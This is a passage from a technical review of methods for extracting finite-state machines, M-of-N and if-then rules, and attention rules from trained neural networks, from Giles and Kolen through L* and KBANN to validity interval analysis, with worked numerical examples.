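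This second argument has two weaknesses. At a fixed speed, a wheel seen through two regions produces at most three different sentences, so a stack is needed only when wheels of every speed are pooled. Also, an observer of a wheel can draw the regions anywhere, whereas in a network trained to accept or reject strings, the output unit already divides the patterns into two groups, and an analyst can use that division to decide where further boundaries are needed.

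### Networks with discrete states

Some researchers responded by changing the networks. Zeng, Goodman and Smyth found in *Learning finite state machines with self-clustering recurrent networks* that second-order networks formed clusters for the states of a machine, but the clusters became unstable on long strings. They therefore made each hidden unit output one of two fixed values, so that small errors could not build up from one step to the next. With this change, the training error no longer varies smoothly with the weights, as backpropagation requires, so training needs a substitute for the true gradient.

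Das and Mozer, in *A Unified Gradient-Descent/Clustering Architecture for Finite State Machine Induction*, kept the smoothness by introducing discrete states gradually. Their design, DOLCE, assumes that the task requires a limited set of true patterns c₁, c₂ and so on, and that each pattern the network produces is one of these with noise added. At every step, it replaces the hidden-unit pattern h with a weighted average

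ĥ = Σᵢ cᵢ p(i | h)

where p(i | h) is the probability that cᵢ was the true pattern. Suppose there are two equally common true patterns, 0.1 and 0.9, and the network produces 0.3. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3, the probabilities are 0.86 and 0.14, and the average is 0.22. If it has a standard deviation of 0.1, the average is 0.10. Das and Mozer lowered the assumed noise as the training error fell, so by the end of training the network had effectively discrete states. A penalty removed true patterns that the task did not need.

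They tested DOLCE on all seven Tomita languages, using 3,000 new strings for each and averaging over ten networks. DOLCE made fewer errors than an ordinary recurrent network, a network that rounded its hidden units throughout training, and a network whose patterns they clustered only after training. The last comparison suggests that ordinary training does not reliably leave patterns in convenient groups.

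In *Fool's Gold*, Kolen pointed out that Zeng and colleagues' units could form clusters only at the corners of the space, much as a digital circuit does, and that efficient algorithms for learning finite-state machines already existed. In his view, DOLCE had moved the clustering from the analysis into the training. Neither design helps explain an ordinary network with continuous activations.

But Kolen conceded that the objection depends on the purpose of the extraction. If a researcher wants a machine and discards the network afterwards, the network's dynamics may not matter. Giles and colleagues had described their networks as a tool for finding an unknown grammar, and the ten-state machine was a success by that standard. The machine is weaker evidence about how the networks worked, because it correctly classified some strings that the networks misclassified.

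### Casey's theorem

Casey (1996), in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation, with Application to Recurrent Neural Networks*, identified conditions under which extraction must succeed. Suppose a network behaves exactly like a finite-state machine, even when a small amount of noise disturbs its hidden units at every step. Casey proved that its hidden-unit space must contain separate regions for the different states of the machine, and that each region has some volume. If the cells are small enough, the procedure of Giles and colleagues will recover the machine.

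Noise also limits what a network can compute. If noise can shift a hidden unit's activation by up to 0.05 in either direction, two activations that require different answers later must be more than 0.1 apart. Otherwise, noise could move both to the same point. At most ten such activations fit between 0 and 1. More hidden units make room for more states, but the number stays finite, so the network cannot keep an unlimited count of the kind that Wiles and Elman's network approximated.

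Casey's original proof of this limit contained a technical error, which Casey addressed in *Correction to Proof That Recurrent Neural Networks Can Robustly Recognize Only Regular Languages*. In *On the effect of analog noise in discrete-time analog computations*, Maass and Orponen similarly concluded that even arbitrarily small amounts of noise reduce the power of a wide range of systems, including networks of spiking neurons, to that of finite-state machines.

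The theorem answers Kolen's objection only for networks that meet its conditions. It does not show whether a particular trained network meets them or how small the cells need to be. In *Analysis of Dynamical Recognizers*, Blair and Pollack (1995) devised a practical test. They began with two regions, one for patterns the network accepts and one for those it rejects. Whenever the same symbol led from one region to two different regions, they split the first region. If the splitting stops, all patterns in a region have the same future behavior, as Kolen's definition of a state requires, and the resulting machine matches the network exactly.

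A computer has to carry out this test on a grid of points, so the splitting always stops eventually. Blair and Pollack therefore compared two grids. If a network really behaves like a finite-state machine, the size of the largest machine should level off as the grid becomes finer. If not, it should keep growing. They applied the test to networks with two hidden units, each at the point in training when it had learned Tomita's examples:

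| Language | States in the smallest correct machine | States found, 200 × 200 grid | States found, 500 × 500 grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 341 | 881 |
| 3 | 5 | 272 | 808 |
| 4 | 4 | 2,052 | 7,248 |
| 5 | 4 | 21 | 7 |
| 6 | 3 | 7,123 | 39,200 |
| 7 | 5 | 264 | 806 |

Only the networks for languages 1 and 5 appeared to be finite-state machines. The network for language 5 had no visible clusters of patterns, so looking for them would have been misleading. With further training, the networks for languages 4 and 6 became machines with four and three states respectively, but those for languages 2, 3 and 7 had not become finite-state machines after 10,000 passes.

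The size of the extracted machine could change abruptly. After 371 passes, the network for language 4 had learned its examples, but the fine grid gave a machine of up to 2,564 states. The next pass moved the weights by a total distance of only 0.004, and the same grid then gave a machine of four states.

These results support Kolen's warning against assuming finite-state behaviour, but they also show that the assumption can be tested. Blair and Pollack's networks had only two hidden units, and a grid this fine would be impractical with many more. With ten hidden units, a grid with 200 points per unit would have about 10²³ points.

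### Jacobsson's review and CrySSMEx

Henrik Jacobsson reviewed the field in a 2005 journal article and again in his doctoral thesis, *Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Jacobsson, 2006). Almost all the methods divided hidden-unit space into regions, ran the network to record its outputs and its transitions between regions, built rules from these observations, and minimized the rule set.

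The methods differed mainly in how they carried out the first two steps. Jacobsson counted eight ways of dividing the space, including equal intervals, k-means and hierarchical clustering, but found no study that compared them. To observe the network, some researchers tried every symbol from every region, as Giles and colleagues had. This guarantees a complete machine, but much of the search can go to sequences that never occur in practice. Others recorded what the network did on typical strings. This scales better, but it may miss some transitions, and one region may appear to lead to several others after the same symbol. Some researchers handled these conflicts by keeping only the most frequent transition. Others recorded how often each transition occurred, which produces a machine with probabilities.

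Jacobsson also found no study that had measured the fidelity of extracted machines separately from their accuracy. Most researchers had used networks that performed well, for which the two measures are nearly the same. A faithful machine extracted from a network that performs badly would be inaccurate too, so such networks would be a much better test of whether extraction describes the network or merely recovers the task.

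Jacobsson accepted the argument in Kolen's *Fool's Gold* that dividing a continuous space can give ambiguous results. But Jacobsson's thesis notes Peter Tiňo's objection to Kolen's example of a spinning wheel. The wheel moves continuously, so the observer chooses when to look as well as where to draw the regions, whereas a recurrent network already moves in separate steps. Jacobsson thought the useful question was how closely a finite machine approximates a network, not whether the two are identical.

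Jacobsson's extractor, CrySSMEx, builds a series of increasingly detailed machines. It starts with a single state that contains every recorded pattern. The algorithm splits a state if it leads to more than one output, or if the same symbol leads from it to more than one next state. It then merges states unless the recorded data show that their future outputs could differ. It repeats these steps until no ambiguity remains, but the analyst can stop earlier and use a smaller, probabilistic machine. The algorithm uses distances between patterns only to place the boundaries between states, not to decide which states to split or merge.

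In *Automated Abstraction of Dynamic Neural Systems for Natural Language Processing*, Jacobsson, Frank and Federici applied a version of CrySSMEx to a network with 1,000 recurrent units. The weights to and between these units were random and fixed, and only the later layers learned to predict the next word. The data came from 200 new sentences of one form, such as "boys that see girl like woman".

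The first machine after the single-state one had five states, one for each kind of prediction the network made: a noun, a singular verb, a plural verb, "that" or the end of the sentence. It did not track whether the first noun was singular or plural, so after "that" it moved to the singular-verb or plural-verb state with fixed probabilities, although the network itself always predicted the correct form. The next machine had seven states, with two each for predicting nouns and "that". Comparing the two machines shows which distinctions the five-state one missed. But all the machines describe the network only on sentences of this form, and other sentences could require different states.

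### Learning a machine from queries

Jacobsson reports that Vahed and Omlin extracted machines without looking at the hidden units. They recorded a network's answers to every string up to a certain length and gave them to an algorithm that constructs machines from examples. In their comparison, this recovered the correct machine more often than clustering did. The drawback is the number of strings required. An alphabet of two symbols gives about two million strings of length 20 or less, and an alphabet of ten gives more than 10²⁰.

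In 2018, Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav reduced the number of strings by choosing them during extraction. They used Dana Angluin's 1987 algorithm L*, which Kolen had cited as an existing way to learn finite-state machines. L* learns by querying whether a given string belongs to the language and whether a proposed machine is correct. If the machine is wrong, L* must be given a counterexample, a string that the machine misclassifies.

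Suppose a network accepts strings in which the number of 1s is a multiple of three. It accepts the empty string and rejects 1, 10 and 11. The simplest machine that fits has two states and rejects everything after the first 1. The string 111 is a counterexample, because the network accepts it. L* then compares what happens when another 1 follows each beginning:

| Beginning | Network's answer | Answer after one more 1 |
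|---|---|---|
| Empty string | Accept | Reject |
| 1 | Reject | Reject |
| 11 | Reject | Accept |

The rows for 1 and 11 differ, so these beginnings must lead to different states, and L* constructs the correct three-state machine. It never merges two beginnings that have been found to lead to different answers, which is consistent with Kolen's definition of a state.

Running the network answers the first kind of query. The second is harder because nobody can check a proposed machine on infinitely many strings. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav used hidden-unit space to search for counterexamples. They began with a very coarse partition of the space, which defines a second, rough machine, and looked for strings on which it disagreed with the machine from L*. They then ran the network on each such string. If the network contradicted the machine from L*, the string was a counterexample. Otherwise, the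 partition had put patterns that lead to different responses to the same later input into one region, and they split that region. In lecture slides, Weiss (2021) accordingly labels the method as L* with "Iterative Quantisation".

A badly placed boundary therefore does less harm than in earlier methods, because it can make the search miss a counterexample but does not add a false state to the final machine. Even if the search finds no disagreement, the machine may still differ from the network on an untested string. Weiss's slides also list extensions to context-free grammars and to machines that assign numbers to strings instead of accepting or rejecting them.

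### From machines to programs

The 2024 study by Muškardin and colleagues compared clusters with the known states of machines. When k-means was given as many clusters as the machine had states, it separated the states perfectly in only 4% of the 1,350 networks for regular languages. With eight times as many clusters, it did so in 58%. The networks evidently tended to use several groups of patterns for one state, as Servan-Schreiber and colleagues had found with the Reber grammar. An analyst should therefore start with too many regions and use minimization to merge them.

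Muškardin and colleagues also trained linear classifiers to identify the correct state from the hidden-unit pattern. The better of two types made no errors in 1,235 of the 1,350 networks, so the states usually occupied separable regions even where k-means had failed to find them. However, training the classifier required labels from a machine the researchers already knew. For context-free languages, it separated the states perfectly in only 43 of 600 networks, even though it had to identify only the machine's state and not the contents of its stack.

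A machine with many states is hard to read, so some researchers have tried to replace its table of transitions with a short program. In the parity machine, for example, the next state is always the XOR of the current state and the input, so one formula can replace all four transitions. In 2024, Eric Michaud, Max Tegmark and colleagues automated this step in a method called MIPS. They trained recurrent networks on 62 algorithmic tasks, converted the hidden-unit patterns into whole numbers, and searched for formulas that reproduced the transitions and outputs. MIPS then wrote the formulas as Python code, and it solved 32 of the tasks.

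This approach is harder to apply to transformers, because they do not pass a single hidden-unit pattern from one symbol to the next. Each token can draw on the patterns of all earlier tokens, so there is no one space to divide into states. In 2023, Dan Friedman, Alexander Wettig and Danqi Chen instead restricted a transformer during training so that its parts would end up reading and writing discrete variables, which let them convert the trained model directly into a Python program. As with DOLCE, the conversion depends on how the model was trained, so it cannot be applied to an ordinary transformer.

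## Turning weights into if-then rules

Finite-state machines suit networks that read sequences, but for feedforward networks that classify inputs, researchers wrote if-then rules. A bank may have to tell an applicant why it refused a loan, and a doctor may not trust a diagnosis that comes without reasons. Lu, Setiono and Liu (1995) add in *NeuroRule* that people can check explicit rules and turn them into database queries, for example to retrieve every customer a rule covers.

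Expert systems, programs that reason from the stated knowledge of specialists, also used rules. Baron (1994) explains in *Knowledge Extraction From Neural Networks* that getting this knowledge from the specialists was usually the hardest part of building an expert system. A network trained on past cases was therefore an attractive alternative source. In 1988 Stephen Gallant built a network for medical diagnosis with units for symptoms, diseases and treatments. To explain a conclusion, the program added the inputs that supported it to a rule, starting with the largest weight, until their total weight exceeded that of all the inputs left out. If the weights are 5, 3, 2 and 1, the first input is not enough, because the other three add up to 6. The first two add up to 8, more than the remaining 3, so they become the conditions of the rule. Doctors judged the rules reasonable, but each one explained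 a single case. Later methods tried to describe the whole network.

### Sorting and judging the methods

By 1995 there were enough methods to need a classification. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, supplied the one that most later reviews adopted. It sorts methods mainly by how far they look inside the network:

| Class | What the analyst does |
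|---|---|
| Decompositional | Writes rules for each hidden and output unit, then combines them |
| Pedagogical | Treats the network as a closed box and writes rules from inputs to outputs, as in TREPAN and validity-interval analysis |
| Eclectic | Examines the internal units, but writes rules that go directly from inputs to outputs |

Andrews and colleagues also proposed four measures of rule quality: accuracy, fidelity, consistency and comprehensibility. *Rule Extraction* (Zhou, 2004) defines accuracy as the share of test cases that the rules classify correctly, and fidelity as the share on which they agree with the network. Rules are consistent if extraction from networks trained in different sessions gives the same answers on test cases. Comprehensibility is measured by counting the rules and the conditions in each, which is crude because a short rule can still be obscure.

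The accuracy of extracted rules can conflict with their fidelity, which is how often they agree with the network. If a network is right on 90 of 100 test cases, rules that always agree with it are also right on 90. Rules that are right on 95 must disagree with it at least five times. Zhou argues that researchers had mixed up two goals, and that they should ignore fidelity if they want a good, readable classifier and ignore accuracy if they want to understand the network.

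### Searching for sufficient subsets

The most direct decompositional method looks for combinations of inputs that turn a unit on whatever the other inputs do. Craven and Shavlik, in *Using Neural Networks for Data Mining*, give an example with five on-off inputs, x₁ to x₅, whose weights are 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4. The unit turns on if its total exceeds 9. Suppose that x₁ and x₂ are on and x₅ is off. The total is then at least 10, because x₃ can only raise it and x₄ has no effect. This gives a valid rule. Without the condition on x₅, the total could fall to 6, so the condition is necessary. The complete set has three rules:

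- If x₁, x₂ and x₃ are on, the unit is on.
- If x₁ and x₂ are on and x₅ is off, the unit is on.
- If x₁ and x₃ are on and x₅ is off, the unit is on.

Testing a rule takes only a short sum, with every input the rule does not mention set to its least helpful value, but there can be too many rules to test. A rule can require each input to be on, require it to be off or leave it out, so n inputs allow 3ⁿ rules, which is 243 for five inputs and about 3.5 billion for 20. The signs of the weights reduce this number, because an input with a positive weight can help turn the unit on only by being on, and one with a negative weight only by being off. This leaves 2ⁿ candidates, about a million for 20 inputs, but the number still doubles with each added input.

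Even a perfect search could not avoid the problem, because the list of valid rules can be enormous. If 20 inputs have equal weights and any ten of them turn the unit on, there are 184,756 ways to choose the ten, and each is a separate, non-redundant rule.

Researchers therefore searched only part of the space. In 1988, Kazumi Saito and Ryohei Nakano limited the number of conditions in a rule and considered only combinations that occurred in the training data. With 20 inputs, a limit of four conditions leaves 87,441 candidates instead of 3.5 billion, but the search misses any rule that needs more than four. Their hidden units had no names, so they wrote rules directly from inputs to outputs. *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1993) reports that Saito and Nakano still obtained more than 400 rules for one of a network's 23 output units.

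Fu's *Rule Learning by Searching on Adapted Nets* (1991) introduced a search called KT that produces both rules that confirm a conclusion and rules that reject it. Fu applied KT to detecting wind shear, a sudden change in wind, with infrared sensors. Towell and Shavlik wrote a similar program, SUBSET, to compare with their own method. It first finds sets of positive weights that together exceed a unit's threshold, then finds the sets of negative weights that would cancel each of them. They capped the number of sets because a more faithful description would have needed many more rules.

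### Counting instead of listing

Long lists of rules can hide a simple pattern. Suppose that inputs A, B and C each have a weight of 4 and the threshold is 7. One active input gives 4, which is below the threshold, and two give 8, which is above it. Subset search returns three rules: A and B, A and C, B and C. The single rule "at least 2 of A, B and C" can replace all three. This is an M-of-N rule, which is true when at least M of its N conditions are true. It is equivalent to an ordinary "and" rule when M equals N, and to an ordinary "or" rule when M is 1.

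Towell and Shavlik designed their extraction method to find such rules, and applied it to networks that started from a set of rules instead of random weights. Their program KBANN gives each concept in the starting rules its own unit. For the rule "A if B and C", it sets large weights from B and C and a threshold that B and C can exceed only together. It also adds many connections with small weights, so that training can make use of inputs the rules left out. Backpropagation then corrects the network using examples, and extraction turns the trained network back into rules.

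The extraction has six steps. The table follows a unit whose inputs A to E have weights of 4.1, 4.0, 3.9, 0.7 and 0.5, with a threshold of 7:

| Step | Result in the example |
|---|---|
| 1. Join the closest weights into groups until no two groups are within 0.25 of each other | A, B, C and D, E |
| 2. Replace each weight with its group's average | 4.0 for A, B, C and 0.6 for D, E |
| 3. Remove groups that never matter | D and E are removed |
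| 4. Keep the weights fixed and retrain the thresholds | 7 is still suitable |
| 5. Write the unit as a weighted rule | On if 4 × (number of A, B, C that are on) exceeds 7 |
| 6. Remove the numbers where possible | On if at least 2 of A, B, C are on |

The third step uses two tests to find groups that can be removed. The first is arithmetic. D and E add at most 1.2, which is too little to lift a total of 4 above the threshold, and a total of 8 is above it without them. The second test presents every training example and blocks the input from one group at a time. If blocking a group never changes whether the unit is on, the group is removed. Mozer and Smolensky had measured relevance in much the same way. The second test can remove a group that matters only for inputs outside the training set, which lowers fidelity on those inputs.

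Averaging the weights can change a unit's output, so the thresholds must be retrained. If the threshold were 7.95, B and C would fall just short with their original weights, which give 7.9, but would exceed it with the averaged weights, which give 8.0. During retraining, the logistic function is at least five times as steep as usual, which keeps the units close to fully on or off.

The last step sometimes replaces one weighted rule with several simpler ones. In an example from Towell and Shavlik, a unit is on when

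5.1 × (number of B, C, D, E that are on) + 3.5 × (number of X, Y, Z that are on) > 10

The unit turns on if two of the four inputs in the first group are on, if one of those four and two of the second group (X, Y and Z) are on, or if X, Y and Z are all on. Subset search would list these possibilities as 19 rules. If replacing a weighted rule would take more than five simpler rules, the program leaves it as it is.

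### Tests on DNA

Towell and Shavlik tested the method on two problems from molecular biology. The first was recognising promoters, the places where an enzyme attaches to DNA to begin reading a gene. Each example was a sequence of 57 DNA letters (A, G, T or C), with four input units per position. There were 53 promoters and 53 other sequences. The starting rules came from the biological literature and required exact matches, so they recognised none of the promoters. The second was finding splice junctions, the boundaries of stretches that cells cut out before making a protein. The data were 1,000 sequences of 60 letters, and the 21 starting rules, which came from textbooks, classified 61% of them correctly.

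Towell and Shavlik compared the methods using ten-fold cross-validation, repeated ten times. On promoters, M-of-N rules were significantly more accurate than the rules from SUBSET and from three symbolic learning programs. Their accuracy did not differ significantly from that of the networks. On splice junctions, M-of-N rules, the networks and two of the symbolic programs did not differ significantly, while SUBSET did much worse. The third symbolic program could not handle the starting rules for that problem.

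They also measured fidelity, which researchers who extracted finite-state machines generally had not. The percentages below are for training examples:

| Problem | Method | Number of rules | Agreement with the network | Agreement when the network was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promoters | SUBSET | 322 | 87% | 24% |
| Promoters | M-of-N | Fewer than the 14 starting rules | 99% | 10% |
| Splice junctions | SUBSET | 364 | 86% | 38% |
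| Splice junctions | M-of-N | Fewer than the 21 starting rules | 93% | 31% |

The overall agreement is weak evidence, because the networks made few mistakes on these examples. The last column is more informative, and shows that when a network made a mistake, the M-of-N rules seldom made the same one. Towell and Shavlik explain that disagreements generally come from the combined effect of small weights that the rules omit. Twenty inputs with weights of 0.2 can together add as much to a total as one input with a weight of 4, even though each looks unimportant alone.

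The M-of-N counts also make the rule sets look slightly smaller than they are, because they were taken before the sixth step, which can split one rule into several. A set extracted after training on all the promoter examples had nine rules, compared with about 3,000 connections in the network. One starting rule required six particular letters in a region where the enzyme attaches, and one extracted rule required any three of five of those letters. This makes biological sense, since a protein can form enough bonds with DNA without a perfect match. But five of the nine rules were still weighted sums, some with negative terms, and Towell and Shavlik call the set "somewhat murky".

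The extracted rules gave biologists a claim about DNA to investigate. The starting rules included a condition on the twist of the DNA molecule, but the rules that M-of-N and SUBSET extracted from the trained network did not. One of the symbolic programs also dropped the condition, so its disappearance was not unique to neural networks.

The rules could be more accurate than the network they came from, as was true of some extracted finite-state machines. Towell and Shavlik attribute this to overfitting, in which a network learns accidental features of its training examples. In their earlier tests on promoters, the rules made fewer errors than the networks. After they changed the training to reduce overfitting, the networks were as accurate as the rules.

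Towell and Shavlik also tested M-of-N on an artificial problem with 432 examples, each described by six features. An example belonged to the class if exactly two of six conditions were true. Ordinary rules need 15 versions of this, one for each pair of conditions, but M-of-N needs only "at least two and not at least three". They altered the starting rules of this problem and an easier one in several ways, then trained networks on increasing numbers of examples. In all but one of the cases where the networks could learn their training examples, the M-of-N rules reached perfect accuracy on the whole population with fewer examples than the networks needed.

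### Where the assumptions fail

M-of-N extraction assumes that units are nearly on or off, that weights fall into groups, and that hidden units keep the meanings the starting rules gave them. KBANN makes all three more likely because each of its units begins as a named logical condition with large, equal weights. A network trained from random weights has none of these advantages.

Rounding activations to on or off can change the answer. The unit in the earlier example has three weights of 4 and a threshold of 7. If A and B are hidden units with activations of 0.8 and the third input is off, both count as on under the "2 of 3" rule, so the unit should be on. But each contributes only 3.2, for a total of 6.4, so the unit stays off. Intermediate activations occurred in the network that Rumelhart and colleagues trained to copy eight inputs through three hidden units, where some codes contained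 activations of 0.5.

Weights also don't always fall into groups of similar values. With weights of 5.1, 2.9 and 1.7, counting active inputs is pointless because the inputs are not interchangeable. Sometimes the task makes them interchangeable. Baron describes a network that Laurent Bochereau and Paul Bourgine trained to choose the opening bid in bridge. They replaced similar weights with their averages and found that the total input to one hidden unit closely tracked the number of points in the hand, the standard measure of its strength. Four other hidden units were each tuned to one suit. The unit that tracked points had no clear on and off states, so an M-of-N rule would have described it poorly even though its weights formed groups.

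The third assumption is the hardest to replace. An extracted rule can be correct, but a condition such as "if hidden unit 7 is on" explains little unless somebody knows what unit 7 represents. Craven and Shavlik point out that individual units in a distributed representation may not stand for anything recognisable. Towell and Shavlik found that units in networks built from a starting rule set usually kept their meanings through training. But if the starting rules lacked a concept the task required, training altered existing units to compensate, which made their old labels misleading.

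### Giving hidden units a few levels

Rudy Setiono and Huan Liu dealt with random starting weights by simplifying the network and allowing hidden units more than two levels. With Hongjun Lu they described a system, NeuroRule, that first trains a network with a penalty on large weights, so that unnecessary ones shrink towards zero, and then prunes it. If w is the weight from an input to a hidden unit and v the weight from that hidden unit to an output, the program removes the input connection when, for every output,

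|v × w| ≤ 4η₂

where η₂ is the largest change in the output that the analyst will accept. The 4 comes from the slopes of the activation functions. Removing the connection changes the hidden unit's total by at most |w|. NeuroRule's hidden units use the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped function from −1 to 1 whose slope never exceeds 1, so the hidden activation also changes by at most |w|. The output's total therefore changes by at most |v × w|, and since the slope of the logistic function is at most 0.25, the output itself changes by at most η₂. If the output was within η₁ of its target, and η₁ + η₂ is less than 0.5, the answer stays the same. The program then retrains and repeats, and when no weight meets the condition it removes the one with the smallest product.

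Lu and colleagues tested a network on 1,000 artificial records that gave people's age, salary and seven other attributes. People under 40 belonged to group A if they earned between 50,000 and 100,000. Older age bands had other salary limits, and the seven other attributes were irrelevant. Lu and colleagues reduced the network from 386 connections to 17 and from four hidden units to three, and it still classified 96.3% of the records correctly.

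The next stage is activation discretization, which replaces each hidden unit's continuous activations with a few typical values. The analyst groups the activations that occur on the training data and checks that the network still performs well when every activation takes its group's value. A small example shows why two levels may not be enough. Suppose a hidden unit has weights of 2 from input A and −2 from input B, and feeds two output units through weights of 4. The outputs differ only in their biases, −2 and 2:

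| Inputs | Hidden unit | First output | Second output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A on, B off | 0.96 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Both on or both off | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| A off, B on | −0.96 | 0.00 | 0.14 |

The middle level counts as "off" for the first output and "on" for the second, so dividing the hidden unit into only two levels can't work for both. With three levels, the analyst can write one set of rules from inputs to hidden levels and another from hidden levels to outputs. Combining the two sets gives "A and not B" for the first output and "A or not B" for the second. These combined rules don't mention the hidden unit, so the analyst doesn't have to name it.

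The number of combinations now depends on the hidden units, not the inputs. Three units with three levels each have 27 combinations. But the rules still have to describe each level in terms of the inputs, which is difficult if a hidden unit has many of them. In *Extracting Rules from Neural Networks by Pruning and Hidden-Unit Splitting*, Setiono (1997) treats the levels of such a unit as the classes of a new problem and trains a small network, with its own hidden layer, to predict them. The process repeats until every hidden unit has few inputs.

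*Understanding Neural Networks via Rule Extraction* (Setiono and Liu, 1995) reports that the resulting rules were comparable with decision trees in accuracy, number of rules and conditions per rule. However, the rules may reveal little about how the original 386-connection network worked, even if they describe the pruned 17-connection network faithfully. Pruning and retraining change the network before the rules are extracted, and splitting adds hidden units that the original never had.

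Other researchers changed the training to make rules easier to extract. Setiono (2000), in *Extracting M-of-N rules from trained neural networks*, used inputs of −1 and 1 and passed each connection through the hyperbolic tangent. This makes large weights nearly equal, since a weight of 3 already becomes 0.995. Huynh, in *Improving Rule Extraction from Neural Networks by Modifying Hidden Layer Representation*, rewarded a network for keeping its hidden-unit patterns far apart, and obtained fewer rules on four data sets without losing accuracy. El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023) reviewed 89 papers in *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* and concluded that most methods were still suited to shallow networks.

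### Rules for attention in transformers

Language models are far too large to search every unit's weights, but researchers have begun to write rules for some parts of them. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) studies attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, in the language model GPT-2 small. The rules are meant to describe what determines where the model attends, which attribution graphs leave out.

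Friedman and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to divide the patterns entering and leaving each head into latents. Apart from a constant and a function that sets negative values to zero, an output latent's activation is a weighted average over the tokens read so far:

activation = Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ, where aᵢ = e^(sᵢ) / Σₘ e^(sₘ)

Here vᵢ measures how strongly token i promotes the output latent, and sᵢ how well it matches what the current token is looking for. The head's weights determine both, through the latents active at each token. Three kinds of rule follow:

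| Rule | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Skip-gram | The latent is active if one item appears earlier and another appears now | "If" earlier, "then" now |
| Absence | An additional item suppresses the latent | "://" then "com", unless "twitter" also appears |
| Counting | The activation depends on how often an item appears | Higher when "games" occurs several times |

Absence rules arise because the attention weights aᵢ always add up to 1. An earlier token that promotes the latent with v = 1 and s = 2 receives all the attention if it is the only token, and the activation is 1. Adding a distracting token with v = −0.1 and s = 3 splits the attention into 0.27 and 0.73, which reduces the activation to 0.20. The activation falls mainly because the distractor draws attention away from the first token, since its own negative effect is small. Rules found by subset search guaranteed that a unit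 would turn on whatever its other inputs were, but a skip-gram rule can't guarantee this for a latent because another token may always draw the attention away.

There are again too many combinations to check, since 24,576 input latents give about 600 million pairs of an earlier latent and a current one. For each output latent, Friedman and colleagues kept the 100 earlier latents that most promoted it and the 100 current latents that attended most strongly to each of those, leaving 10,000 pairs. They then ranked the pairs by their weights or by how much the output latent responded to changes in each pair's attention score. About 100 skip-gram rules per latent described a majority of the output latents well, although latents in later layers needed more rules and fitted them less closely. A list of 100 rules is closer to the output of SUBSET than to a handful of M-of-N rules, but the researchers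 could describe when an output latent would be active without first naming it.

Absence rules were common. The paper gives two figures for the share of first-layer latents that have them, over a quarter and over a third, and the share rises in later layers. Between 5% and 25% of texts that matched a skip-gram rule also contained a distractor, and activations were lower in those texts. When Friedman and colleagues added a distractor to the start of texts that had activated first-layer latents, the activations fell, and they fell further with each extra copy. People who look only at the texts that activate a latent most strongly would probably miss such a rule, because those texts don't contain the distractor. There were only a few isolated examples of counting rules.

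The main test was easier than it sounds, because it covered only whether a latent was active and compared the texts that activated it most with random texts that did not activate it at all. Few of the random texts would have resembled the activating ones, so the test could hardly detect rules that were too broad. The rules also rest on the assumptions that one latent at each token determines attention, although several can combine to do so, and that the same latent both attracts attention and promotes the output. They leave out the MLPs between attention layers, so they are incomplete for later layers. Any errors in the sparse autoencoders also carry over into the rules.

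*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) also works from the weights of attention heads, but it assigns roles to latents instead of writing rules. It calls a latent a "query specialist" if it attends mainly to a few others, and a "key hub" if it receives strong attention from several. These labels describe where information can travel but, unlike a rule, don't specify which words in a text will activate a latent.

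## Rules drawn from the behaviour of the whole network

Extracting rules unit by unit works best when hidden units are nearly on or off and have recognisable meanings. Two methods from the mid-1990s need neither condition because their rules refer only to the network's inputs and outputs. Validity interval analysis uses the weights to prove that such rules hold, while TREPAN learns a decision tree from the network's outputs.

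### Proving a rule by contradiction

*Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* (Thrun, 1995) introduced validity interval analysis. To test a rule, the analyst assumes it is false and looks for a contradiction. For the rule "if the inputs lie in these ranges, the output is on", the analyst restricts the inputs to those ranges, requires the output to be 0.5 or less, and lets every hidden unit take any value from 0 to 1.

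The algorithm then narrows these ranges in two alternating phases. In the forward phase, it calculates the highest and lowest activation each unit can have, given the ranges of the units that feed it. In the backward phase, it finds which activations of the feeding units are compatible with the ranges of the units they feed. Both phases use linear programming, a standard way to find the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum under linear constraints. This is possible because each activation range corresponds to a range of total inputs, and a total input is a weighted sum. The ranges never widen. If one becomes empty, no input can break the rule, so the rule is proved.

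As an example, take a network with one input x, between 0 and 1, and two hidden units that happen to be identical:

h₁ = h₂ = σ(10x − 5)

total input to the output unit = 10h₁ − 10h₂ + 1

The two hidden units cancel, so the total is always 1 and the output is always 0.73. The rule to prove is that the output is on for every x. The forward phase bounds each hidden unit between 0.007 and 0.993. If the units could vary separately, the total could be as low as −8.87, so this phase alone cannot prove the rule. Craven (1996) explains in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* that an earlier method by Gallant stopped at this phase.

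The backward phase uses the assumption that the output is off. The total must then be 0 or less, so h₁ must be at least 0.1 below h₂. Since h₂ is at most 0.993, h₁ is at most 0.893, and since h₁ is at least 0.007, h₂ is at least 0.107. These limits restrict x, which narrows both hidden ranges in the next round:

| Round | h₁ is at most | h₂ is at least | Possible values of x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.893 | 0.107 | 0.29 to 0.71 |
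| 2 | 0.793 | 0.207 | 0.37 to 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.693 | 0.307 | 0.42 to 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.593 | 0.407 | 0.46 to 0.54 |
| 5 | 0.493 | 0.507 | None |

In the fifth round, x would have to be both below 0.497 and above 0.503, which is impossible, so the rule is proved. The analyst did not have to interpret either hidden unit or round its activation to on or off.

The method can also fail to prove a true rule. Suppose the network has four copies of the hidden unit, with outgoing weights of 10, −10, 10 and −10. The output is still always 0.73. But the algorithm passes only each unit's range from one layer to the next, so it loses the fact that all four activations are equal. It must therefore allow for the first and third units being low while the second and fourth are high, which would turn the output off. Every value in the four ranges fits some combination that turns the output off, so no range shrinks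 and the rule remains undecided.

The method can still verify narrower rules, because it finds the contradiction when x is restricted to a range over which the hidden activation changes by less than 0.1. Ten such rules cover every x, although one rule would be enough. Craven says the method can miss the most general rules because it treats hidden units as independent.

### Safe positions for a robot arm

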